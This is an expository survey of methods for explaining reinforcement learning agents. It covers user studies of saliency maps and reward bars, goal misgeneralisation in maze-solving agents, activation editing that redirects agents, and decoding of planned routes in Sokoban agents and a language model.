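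Yael Septon and three members of the team then tested reward bars in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022). They asked people which of two kinds of reward an agent preferred, or whether it was indifferent. The bars significantly improved people's answers in both a driving game (127 participants) and Ms. Pac-Man (159 participants).

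Even with bars, people struggled when the preferences were close. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Only 18% of people who saw random clips ranked these correctly, compared with 44% of those who saw random moments with bars and 55% of the best group, who saw well-chosen moments with bars. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%.

Septon and colleagues admit that bars may suit this task too well, since they display the answer almost directly. Bars also show only the types of reward the designers defined. In CoinRun, where the coin was the only source of reward, the display would have a single bar labelled "coin", even as the agent ran past the coin to the end of the level.

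Two bars would still have been useful for the sub-controller in Montezuma's Revenge, one showing the points it expected and the other showing the reward it expected for changing the chosen patch. When the explorer ignored the patch and took the key, the bars could have shown whether the expected points outweighed the expected reward for the patch. The network would have had to learn the two estimates separately for each action, which the 2017 version did not do.

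#### Guessing the goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked the question most directly in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. They then showed 100 people explanations of individual decisions and asked which goal the agent had. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation.

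| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent playing on from a similar situation in training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% |
| Random guessing | 25% |

With about 400 answers for each method, the result for saliency maps is no different from guessing. But for each of the four goals, the most popular answer among people who saw a map was wrong. For the agent trying to lose a life, the most popular answer was that it was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people assume a network finds the same things important as they would with that goal.

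SARFA had helped chess players solve puzzles, and Puri and colleagues concluded that its maps are easier for people to interpret than those from earlier methods. The chess and Ms. Pac-Man results can both be true. A map that highlights the right pieces helps a puzzle solver find a good move. Someone looking at Ms. Pac-Man has to decide which goal the agent is pursuing, and several goals may lead to the same next move, so highlighting the reasons for that move may not show which goal is the right one.

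The reward forecast did well for only one goal, losing a life, where it scored 50.5%. The agent with that goal was the only one with negative rewards, so people could answer from the sign alone. The videos worked best, but they show only the agent's behaviour, not its internal workings.

The test conditions made it hard for any method to do well. The participants were paid members of the public who spent a median of 14 minutes on the whole survey, and some said they found the explanations confusing. The agents also made moves that did not suit their goals. Experts with more time might have done better with the maps, but they would have needed to do much better to match the results from the videos.

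#### Confidence and accuracy

People in Towers and colleagues' survey had little sense of when a saliency map had misled them. They felt confident or very confident about 188 of their 400 answers based on the maps, but only 23.9% of those 188 were right. When the explanation was a sentence describing the next action, accuracy fell as confidence rose. Ratings of how easy an explanation was to use had no clear relationship with accuracy. Similarly, Septon and colleagues had found that reward bars improved people's answers without making them noticeably more confident or satisfied.

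So asking whether people like a saliency map is a poor way to test it. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) describes a study in which participants answered yes or no to whether a map matched their understanding and seemed reasonable. A map could pass that test by confirming a mistaken guess. Many methods have not been tested with people even to that extent. Towers and colleagues cite a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents included a user study. Saulières found that just 55 of 238 works compared their explanations with those of another method.

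Subgoals are harder to test than whole goals. Towers and colleagues knew the right answers for whole goals because they had chosen each agent's reward. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, write that they know of no objective way to determine an agent's "true" sub-goal. A record of the subgoal the meta-controller picked would not be enough, because the explorer can ignore that subgoal, as he did when he left the ladder for the key.

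*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) tested whether explanations from a hierarchical agent help people work with it. In the study, 38 people, most of them experienced gamers, played a cooperative game with the agent. Those who received no explanations did somewhat better than those who did, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.136). People who heard the explanations as audio improved fastest, but they ended up at about the same level as those who received none.

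## Changing goal-tracking activations in maze-playing agents

If a bright spot in a feature map represents an agent's goal, moving the spot should change where the agent goes. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using an agent that guides a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The agent has no meta-controller and no record of a current subgoal, so they had to look for its goals among its activations. The agent, trained by Langosco and colleagues, suited the experiment because it seemed to have two goals, only one of which its trainers intended.

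### Cheese near the corner

In the simplest version of the experiment, Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in the top-right corner of every training maze. When they later put it elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in a new setting the agent still acts capably but earns little reward because it seems to pursue something other than what the reward specified. An agent that kept running into dead ends would also earn little reward, but because it lacked capability.

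To tell these failures apart, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R),\qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

The first is the probability of the path if the agent pursues some reward function *R*, averaged over many such functions. The second is the path's probability if the agent just follows some rule *d* for choosing moves, averaged over many possible rules. The weights η reflect how plausible each *R* or *d* was beforehand. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and the first probability is larger than the second.

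In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent walking to the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck after its starting point changed. The sums are too large to compute for most games, so in the mazes the researchers inferred the goal from the agent's behavior.

An agent can also learn to treat a means to an end as a goal. In another of their games, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. When keys instead outnumbered chests two to one, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

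#### Why training leaves the wrong goal in place

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains how an agent can keep the wrong goal even if some training mazes penalise it. Suppose returns in each maze range from 0 to 1, and training stops once the agent's average return is within 0.02 of the best possible. If the cheese is away from the corner in only 1% of the mazes, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training can stop while the agent still has the wrong goal.

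To fix this, they choose training mazes where the agent has high regret, which is the best possible return minus the agent's actual return. An agent that ignores the cheese has the most regret when the cheese is far from the corner, so it gets more of those mazes. They prove that an agent that comes close to minimising its worst-case regret cannot misgeneralise in this way. In their experiments, existing regret-based methods made the error less common than random sampling did, but did not eliminate it.

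Langosco and colleagues tried a simpler change, letting the cheese appear anywhere in a square region at the corner. The larger the region, the more often the agent found cheese placed at random in the whole maze. But the corner still attracted the agent until the region was quite large.

The agent that Mini and colleagues studied came from this series. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. Heading for the corner usually brought the mouse close, but it still had to find the cheese, so heading for the corner and heading for the cheese were both useful habits. When the cheese can be anywhere, the two habits can lead to different places. The same agent goes to the cheese in some mazes, towards the corner in others, and to neither in a few.

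### Predicting which goal it pursues

Mini and colleagues first asked whether anything about a maze predicts which way the mouse will go. They looked for decision squares, where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. They discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in its usual training area, which left 5,239 runs. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, which is also the accuracy of always guessing "cheese".

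They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of measurements. Three measurements were enough to predict the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

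The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these three measurements was larger. Predictions based on all three make a little over a third fewer errors than always guessing the same outcome. This is good evidence that the mouse's choice of goal depends on the maze, although much about it remains unexplained.

The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most, and accuracy fell to 75.9% without it. An earlier blog post from the project, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues, 2023), shows the mouse detouring four squares for cheese near the corner in one maze, but not two squares for cheese farther from the corner in another.

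The effect of the third measurement, the straight-line distance to the cheese, is more surprising. Reward loses value with each step, so an agent that maximised its return would respond to how many steps away the cheese was, not how close it looked in the image. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it, but they are less sure of this effect than of the effect of the number of steps. Dropping the straight-line distance lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points and dropping the number of steps lowers it by only 0.5, probably because the two are so closely correlated that either can largely replace the other. They repeated the analysis on 13 networks with different training regions. The other two measurements had the expected sign in every network, but the straight-line distance had no effect in three and the opposite sign in a fourth.

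### Eleven maps that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 feature maps of 16 by 16 cells, or 32,768 activations in all. Mini and colleagues looked through the maps while moving the cheese around a maze, and found 11 in which the high activations moved with the cheese. In map 55, the one they studied most, activations are positive at the cheese and slightly negative almost everywhere else.

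They selected these maps by eye, and pictures of this agent can be misleading, so the maps needed a test. In a separate analysis, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) made saliency maps for a maze where the mouse was equally far from the cheese and the top-right boundary. The saliency maps strongly highlighted the area near the cheese, but the mouse set off in the opposite direction.

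The mouse did not seem to treat the corner as a subgoal on the way to the cheese. When the researchers started it in the corner, with a direct path to the cheese on its left, it had less than a 10% chance of going left.

#### Replacing the activations

If the 11 maps encode only the cheese's location, it shouldn't matter which maze their activations come from, as long as the cheese is in the same place. Mini and colleagues tested this prediction.

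1. Run the network on one maze and record the likeliest action at the decision square.
2. Run it on a second maze with different walls, and store the activations of the 11 maps.
3. Run it on the first maze again, but overwrite the 11 maps with the stored activations before the later layers use them.
4. Check whether the likeliest action has changed.

Across 200 mazes, the most likely action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The maps therefore affect the choice mostly through the location of the cheese. They also seem to carry some information about the rest of the maze, since the action sometimes changed even when the cheese was in the same place.

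A second version of the test gave weaker results. It measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes and included a control group of 11 randomly chosen maps.

| Maps replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking maps | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other maps | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the cheese-tracking maps were the only ones whose replacement had more effect when the cheese was elsewhere. But replacing them had more effect than replacing the other maps even when the cheese was in the same place, which would be odd if they carried only the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked maps with an unusually large influence on the agent. They also point out that an average does not distinguish many tiny changes from a few large ones. Reversing one decision at a junction could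 greatly change the mouse's path but hardly affect an average over the whole maze.

#### Moving the bright spot

In the most direct test, Mini and colleagues created a bright spot by setting a single activation in map 55 to +5.5, then let the rest of the network run as usual. They had tried a range of values and picked the one that worked best in one maze. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Sometimes it ignored the edited spot, much as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

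To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated

$$P_{\text{path}}=\sqrt[t]{\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

Here *t* is the number of steps on the shortest path from the start to the target, and π(*a*<sub>i</sub> | *s*<sub>i</sub>) is the probability that the agent takes the correct step *a*<sub>i</sub> from square *s*<sub>i</sub>. If a path has two steps with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the result is √0.36 = 0.6. Taking the root prevents a distant square from scoring lower just because the path to it is longer.

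In 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 with the edit to map 55, and 0.695 when the researchers set one activation to +1.0 in each of the 11 maps. A mouse with a 0.695 probability of taking each step correctly would have only a 2.6% chance of walking ten steps without a mistake, so these averages are not success rates. The results also varied widely between squares, with the edits working best near the usual route to the top-right corner and less well farther away. In a comment on the blog post, one of the researchers guessed that the edits would bring the mouse to the top left of a large maze about half the time, and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

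Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also track cheese in ways that the 11 maps do not include. Hilton and colleagues found a similar result in CoinRun, where removing the buzzsaw feature caused fewer collisions than making the buzzsaws invisible.

### Belief or desire

The blog post presents map 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivations". A reader objected that the map might only encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. If someone falsely tells you that your keys are in the kitchen, you will go there because they changed what you believe, not what you want. Editing the map could similarly redirect the mouse by giving it a false belief about the cheese's location.

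Another experiment from the project supports the objection. Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with and without cheese, and subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector from the activations throughout a run, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese.

Adding the vector had no effect on the probability that the mouse went for the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If the vector represented a desire for cheese, adding it might be expected to make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese, and it should work wherever the cheese was. The researchers think that subtracting the vector probably stops the network from detecting cheese at that location, although in a few mazes the mouse behaved differently than it would have with no cheese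 there.

In reply to the objection, the researchers argued that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that are not themselves motivations. They also said that by "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant a part of the network that attracts the agent to a location that moves with the cheese. Under that definition, changing where the agent registers the cheese would count as changing its motivation.

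The other reply was that the maps have different effects. Edits to maps 55 and 88 affect the mouse similarly, but edits to map 42 seem to work only in certain parts of the maze. The researchers therefore think of each map as the input to a slightly different routine for pursuing cheese under particular conditions.

The first reply relies on a definition, and someone who finds a belief in map 55 could accept all the same facts. The second offers evidence, but several routines could use the same information about location in different ways. The reader also raised a practical difference, which is that a more capable agent might make complicated plans, and changing one of its beliefs would not reliably control what it did. One of the researchers agreed.

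#### An experiment that could separate them

The two readings are hard to tell apart in this agent because it never had a reason to avoid cheese. A researcher could train a new agent in mazes with either a light or a dark floor. The agent would gain 10 points for reaching cheese on a light floor and lose 10 points for reaching it on a dark floor, where it would have to reach a gem instead. The two readings predict different results on the dark floor.

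| What the map encodes | Activation at the cheese | Effect of creating a bright spot |
|---|---|---|
| Where the cheese is | As high as on a light floor | The mouse avoids the spot |
| Where the agent is trying to go | Low at the cheese, high at the gem | The mouse approaches the spot |

The results would apply to the new agent and not necessarily to map 55. An easier check would use an existing network, the one trained with the cheese always in the corner square. Turner, who supervised the project, reports in a follow-up post that this agent never goes out of its way for cheese. If one of its maps still tracked the cheese's position in the maze, the agent would be tracking cheese without pursuing it. Finding no such map would be inconclusive, because the network may never have learned to detect cheese.

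The same ambiguity affects the agent's other goal. Turner compared activations from a maze with those from a copy with a new corridor to the extreme top-right corner. Adding the difference vector to the activations attracted the mouse to the corner, and often worked in other mazes too. Subtracting it did almost nothing. Mini and colleagues suggest that the vector raises the priority of reaching the corner. But the two mazes differ only in whether a path to the corner exists, so the vector could equally represent the existence of that path.

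### Where the wrong goal arises

In July 2023, another researcher looked for the point in the same network where the corner replaces the cheese. Some feature maps in the last convolutional layer correspond to directions. The activations in map 121 have a large sum when the mouse should go up, and those in map 73 do when it should go right.

When the cheese was in its usual training area and the total in map 121 was above 30, the path to the cheese almost certainly led up, and the mouse went up. When the cheese was elsewhere and the total was that high, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time, but the cheese was usually in another direction. Map 73 showed the same pattern at decision squares. When its total was above 30, the mouse went right 98% of the time, although the cheese was to the right in only 33% of those mazes. In the others, the path to the right led to the corner.

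The final layers therefore used the direction signals in the same way as before. Those signals pointed to the corner, so the error must have arisen earlier in the network.

To check that map 121 affects behaviour, the researcher set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is rarely useful. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%, confirming that the map had been sending it the wrong way in many mazes. But the gain was modest, and at least nine other maps also seemed to signal directions.

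The researcher's self-described wild guess about the cause is that the mouse learned to go to the corner early in training, and that later learning about cheese never quite removed the habit.

Brown and Young (2026) provide some indirect support in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 maze agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, then trained most of them again with another object as the goal. After the second stage, features of the first goal often still attracted the agents, even when the second goal did not share them.

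Brown and Young measured these preferences without looking inside the network. They gave each agent a choice between two objects, with 100 mazes for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which one it reached first. They then gave every object *A* a score such that

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B))}}$$

An object that scores one point more than another should be chosen about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even though they had never had to choose between two rewarded objects in training.

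Shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than colour did. But an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Anyone labelling an agent's goal from its training alone could easily pick the wrong feature.

### An agent that collects keys in order

The mouse has only one object to find, but in 2026 a researcher studied an agent that has to find several, in a maze game called Heist. The player collects up to three keys to open coloured locks, first blue, then green, then red, and finally reaches a gem. The agent's network had five convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the mouse's.

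The researcher replayed the same walk down a corridor four times, changing only the object at the end. The same feature maps responded to all four objects, although the researcher had expected to find separate maps for the different targets. A map's mean activation rose and fell in nearly the same way each time, but at a different overall level for each object. The average correlation between these curves was 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth.

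A second network, trained to break the activations down into simpler features, did not find a separate feature for each object either. An overlay would therefore not easily show which key the agent was pursuing. Rescaling each frame by its own maximum could remove the difference in activation level that distinguishes one target from another.

#### Negative activations mark unfinished business

Some of these maps had large areas of strongly negative activation along the corridors the agent still had to visit. Each time the agent collected an object, the activations around it rose to nearly zero. Over one game, the mean activation of map 18 in the fourth layer rose from −12.6 to −0.8.

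The researcher tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. Normally, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. When the researcher set the activations in three of the arms to zero, it went to the remaining arm in every test, even though all the corridors were still open. After the researcher shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the areas set to zero, whatever they contained. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 maps was enough to produce this effect every time.

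This is strong evidence that the negative activations help determine where the agent goes, but the belief-or-desire objection still applies. A key disappears from the screen when the agent collects it, so an activation near zero could mean "nothing here" as easily as "no need to go here". Redrawing a key after the agent had collected it would help distinguish between these meanings.

#### What an overlay would show

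Suppose a map has three areas with activations of −12, −6 and 0, and the agent has finished with the last of them. An overlay that sets negative values to zero would be blank. An overlay that shifts and scales the values to run from 0 to 1 would be worse, because it would leave the first area dark, cover the second in half-transparent white and cover the third in solid white. A viewer would conclude that the agent was heading for the third area, the only one it had no reason to visit.

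The researcher avoided this by drawing the strongly negative areas in blue over the game frame. Trim and Grayston also chose a two-sided colour scale for the cheese-seeking mouse, so low activations would stand out as well as high ones.

A viewer who can see the negative values still has to work out what they mean. In the mouse's map 55, they seem to mean very little, since the blog post reports that replacing them all with smoother values hardly affected the redirection. In an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* finds negative values at obstacles, where they cut off plans that would not work. So a negative area may be somewhere the agent still has to go or somewhere it can't go, or it may not matter.

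#### Edits outside the normal range

The researcher also found a much cruder way to redirect the key-collecting agent. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the fourth layer made it go for the green key first 94% of the time, while subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52% of the time. Activations become less negative as the game goes on, so raising them may mimic a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. The researcher could not explain why lowering them favoured the red key.

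Such edits can put the network into a state that never occurs in play. When the researcher changed one cell of one map at a time, most changes that redirected the agent required values well above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. These changes show what the network can be made to do, but the mechanism may differ from the one it normally uses to pick a target. Setting activations to zero is more convincing because zero is an ordinary value in these maps.

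The results come from one game and a small network, mostly at a single point in training. Negative areas also marked unvisited places at other points in training, but the roles of individual maps changed.

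## Drawing the moves an agent is going to make

A bright spot over the cheese in a maze can show where an agent is heading, but not how it will get there. For some agents, researchers can also draw the route before the agent makes any of the moves. Most of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse.

### A puzzle that punishes mistakes

Each level has four boxes and four marked targets, and the player has to get every box onto a target. The player can push a box but can't pull it, so a box in a corner is stuck. One careless push can make the level impossible to finish.

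*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban agent called DRC. Unlike Director, DRC has no world model, and its designers did not program it to search through possible moves. It earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and it loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for each step. After training, it solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen.

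Its network has three convolutional layers, each with its own memory. Each memory consists of 32 feature maps of 8 by 8 cells, one cell for each square of the board. At each step of the game, the network runs through all three layers three times before it chooses an action. Each run is called a tick.

The agent solves more levels if researchers make it stand still for a few steps first. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar agent that often walked in circles at the start of a level. Its plan became longer and more accurate over the first few steps, and the researchers found that training encouraged the circling because it gave the network more time to compute.

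### Predicting what will happen on each square

For every square, Bush and colleagues asked from which direction the agent will next step onto it, and in which direction the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers to each question were up, down, left, right and never.

For each question, they trained a simple classifier that uses only the 32 activations at that square. It gives every answer *k* a score:

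$$l_k = \mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{g}$$

Here **g** is the list of activations and **w**<sub>k</sub> is a list of 32 learned weights. The classifier picks the answer with the highest score. With five answers, it has only 160 weights, far too few for it to work out a route by itself.

The right answer for most squares is "never", so a classifier could be very accurate by always answering "never". The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the squares where, say, "up" is correct and is usually right when it answers "up". They averaged this score over the five answers. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the contents of the board instead of the activations. A perfect score is 1, and the table gives the averages for the network's second layer.

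| Input to the classifier | Agent's next step onto the square | Next push of a box off the square |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at that square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Board contents at that square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Activations at that square and its neighbours | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Board contents at that square and its neighbours | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The comparison is easy to beat, because nobody could tell from a single empty square whether a box will cross it. But the high scores from single squares show that the network stores information about each square's future in the matching cell, so a researcher can draw the predictions on the board as arrows.

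Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as an ordered list of future actions. Classifiers that used a layer's entire memory, and had 64 times as many weights, predicted these actions only modestly better than classifiers that used the board. The network seems to store its plan as a map rather than a list, so the arrows don't show the order of the moves, such as which box the agent will push first.

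The arrows usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, and they often show a complete solution early in the level. Some arrows are missing or wrong, especially where the agent has to walk from one box to another, but later steps nearly always correct these mistakes.

Drawing the arrows after every tick shows the plan forming. Paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the first path took a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the way to another box and its target. Over the next few ticks, the arrows shifted to a longer route that left the corridor clear.

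### Changing the planned route

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues added a classifier's weights for one answer to the activations at a square:

$$\mathbf{g}' = \mathbf{g} + \mathbf{w}_k$$

Adding **w**<sub>k</sub> to the activations at a square raises the score for answer *k* by **w**<sub>k</sub> · **w**<sub>k</sub>, which is always positive. The researchers tried this in 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and in another 200 where it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without any changes, the agent chose the short route. The researchers added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

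In the third layer, this worked in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the pushing levels. Random weights of a similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1%. In the walking levels, results varied widely between sets of random weights, so disturbing the short route was probably sometimes enough to send the agent the other way.

A further experiment is harder to explain as a disturbance, because the intervention improved the agent's play, which random damage to a network would rarely do. In 200 levels, the agent started near a box at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Without intervention, it always failed these levels, typically by pushing the first box onto a target in the entrance and shutting itself out. Adding an arrow that led the agent into the corridor, or one that moved the box out of the way, let it solve levels it had failed before.

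### Feature maps that store one kind of move

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that an agent's plan is visible in individual feature maps, without a classifier. The researchers inspected all 96 maps of another DRC agent and labelled 20 as storing pushes in a single direction. A "box down" map, for example, is strongly active at every square from which the agent will push a box down. They labelled another 10 as storing the agent's own moves in a single direction, and 29 as combining several directions.

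Some maps are most useful for predicting moves up to 10 steps ahead, and others for moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network store two plans for the same square. If one box will cross it going right and another will later cross it going down, the second push stays in a long-term map until the first is over.

These maps need correcting before they are drawn. Many are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, the size of the shift varies between maps, and in some a planned push appears as a strongly negative value. The researchers estimated the shift for every map and corrected it in their pictures. A simple white overlay of an uncorrected map could put the plan on the wrong squares or leave it out.

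Learned 3-by-3 filters extend the plan by connecting the maps from one tick to the next. A box pushed down moves one square, so one filter extends activity in the "box down" map to the square below. Another extends it to the square above, which lengthens a path backwards from a target. Weaker filters connect maps for different directions, so a path can turn.

#### Two routes to one target

The researchers show how this works on a board with two equally short routes from a box to its target. If the target is two squares down and two squares right of the box, for example, the agent could push the box down first or right first.

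1. Filters that respond to boxes and targets start the paths. The "down" and "right" maps both become active at the box. Next to the target, "right" becomes active on the square to its left and "down" on the square above it.
2. The extension filters lengthen these paths, forwards from the box and backwards from the target.
3. The turning filters join the pieces at the two corners, so that both routes begin to connect the box to the target.
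4. Negative contributions at the target and at any walls stop the paths from growing past them.
5. Meanwhile, the maps compete at the box. Each strengthens itself and weakens the others. "Down" has a slight advantage in its weights, so it wins, and the route that starts by going right fades.

The competition can turn a tiny lead into a clear choice. As a made-up example, suppose "down" starts at 0.50 and "right" at 0.48, and in each round a map gains half its own value and loses half the other's. After one round, the values are 0.51 and 0.47. The gap doubles every round, so after five they are 0.81 and 0.17. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" maps, both routes stayed active.

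#### Backing out of a dead end

The same filters can erase a path. In one large level, a path growing backwards from the target passed a side turning, rounded a corner and ran into a wall. The activations at the wall were strongly negative, and the extension filters spread these negative values back along the path. As the path faded, another grew from the side turning and eventually reached the box.

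The researchers then forced the values at the wall to be positive. The path no longer faded, and the plan went straight through the wall. They repeated this test on fading paths from 512 levels. The change stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-term maps but only 48.9% for the short-term maps, where negative values also help in the competition between directions.

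### Testing the stored moves

If the plan is in these maps, the agent should play badly when it can't carry their contents from one step to the next. The researchers erased what the 59 plan maps had stored from earlier steps, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 maps reduced it by 10.5%. The number of maps accounts for only part of this difference, since erasing 37 randomly chosen plan maps still reduced the share by 41.3%.

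They also edited the activations to change the action the agent was about to take, and measured how often this worked over 10,000 steps.

| Activations edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Maps for box pushes | 86.3% |
| Maps for the agent's own moves | 53.2% |
| Box pushes, using a classifier's weights | 82.5% |
| Agent's moves, using a classifier's weights | 20.7% |

The maps for the agent's own moves scored lower partly because they affect its actions only when it isn't pushing a box, and the test also included times when it was. The classifiers did worse because they gave weight to some maps that merely correlated with the plan. An arrow can therefore correctly predict a move even if some of the activations used to draw it have no effect on that move.

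The account of how plans grow also led to a fix for one of the agent's failures. On boards much larger than those used in training, the activations faded before the paths met. In one type of zigzag level, the agent failed whenever the board was more than 15 squares wide. Multiplying the weights that extend and maintain the plan by 1.2 let the agent solve these levels on boards up to 25 squares wide.

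Four networks trained from different random starting weights developed similar maps and filters. The researchers can't yet explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving it by one square sometimes changes the whole plan.

### Decoding the plans of a language model

Plans are harder to decode and test in a network that isn't laid out like the board. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal in grids written as text. They then trained classifiers to recover the grid from the model's activations. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear classifier identified 39.1% of the squares correctly, and a small neural network identified 75.7%.

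Another decoder predicted the model's moves. Using activations from after the model had written out its reasoning, it got the first move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did best at predicting the first five moves from activations recorded before the reasoning, but got all five right only 7.3% of the time. (Guessing would succeed about once in a thousand attempts.)

The decoded grids could help distinguish a mistaken belief from a different goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one, so the model may have been aiming for the goal with an inaccurate map. However, editing a single layer at the positions where the classifiers found this information did not change the model's moves. Edits changed the moves only when the researchers made them at certain other positions and in every layer at once. The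 evidence that the model acts on the decoded grid is therefore much weaker than the evidence that DRC acts on its arrows.

### Recording expected outcomes during training

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) avoid the need for decoding. As their agent learns the value of each action, it also learns which future situations that value is based on.

In Q-learning, the agent updates the value of taking action *a* in situation *s* after seeing the reward *r* and the next situation *s*′:

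$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma Q(s',a^*)-Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here *a*\* is the action with the highest value in *s*′, and α sets how far each update goes. Yau and colleagues update a second table, **H**, in the same way:

$$\mathbf{H}(s,a)\leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s,a)+\alpha\big[\mathbf{1}_{s,a}+\gamma \mathbf{H}(s',a^*)-\mathbf{H}(s,a)\big]$$

Each entry **H**(*s*, *a*) is a list of numbers, one for every possible combination of situation and action, which the researchers call a belief map. The term **1**<sub>s,a</sub> has a 1 for the current combination and zeros everywhere else, so the map gradually comes to hold the expected number of future visits to each combination, with later visits discounted. The researchers prove that if both tables start at zero and each reward depends only on the current situation and action, multiplying each expected number of visits by the matching reward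 and adding the results always gives exactly *Q*(*s*, *a*).

In a game where a taxi has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination, researchers coloured each square by the agent's prediction of how often it would go there. Early in a trip, the picture showed several possible routes on top of one another. The routes narrowed to a single path as the taxi drove on.

The maps can also reveal an agent's false expectations. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past experience. Its belief map showed that it overestimated the chance of going bust after taking another card, which explained why it stopped early. Simulating the agent's future games would not have revealed this error, because a simulation uses the real odds.

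#### Why the values are not enough

Yau and colleagues argue that nobody can recover these expectations from the value estimates after training. In their example, an agent can go to an upper or a lower position. At either position, the better action earns 2 points and the worse one earns 1. With no discounting, going up and going down are both worth 2, so someone who knows only that the starting position is worth 2 can't tell which way the agent expects to go. The agent's belief map would show this, because the expected visits would be in different places.

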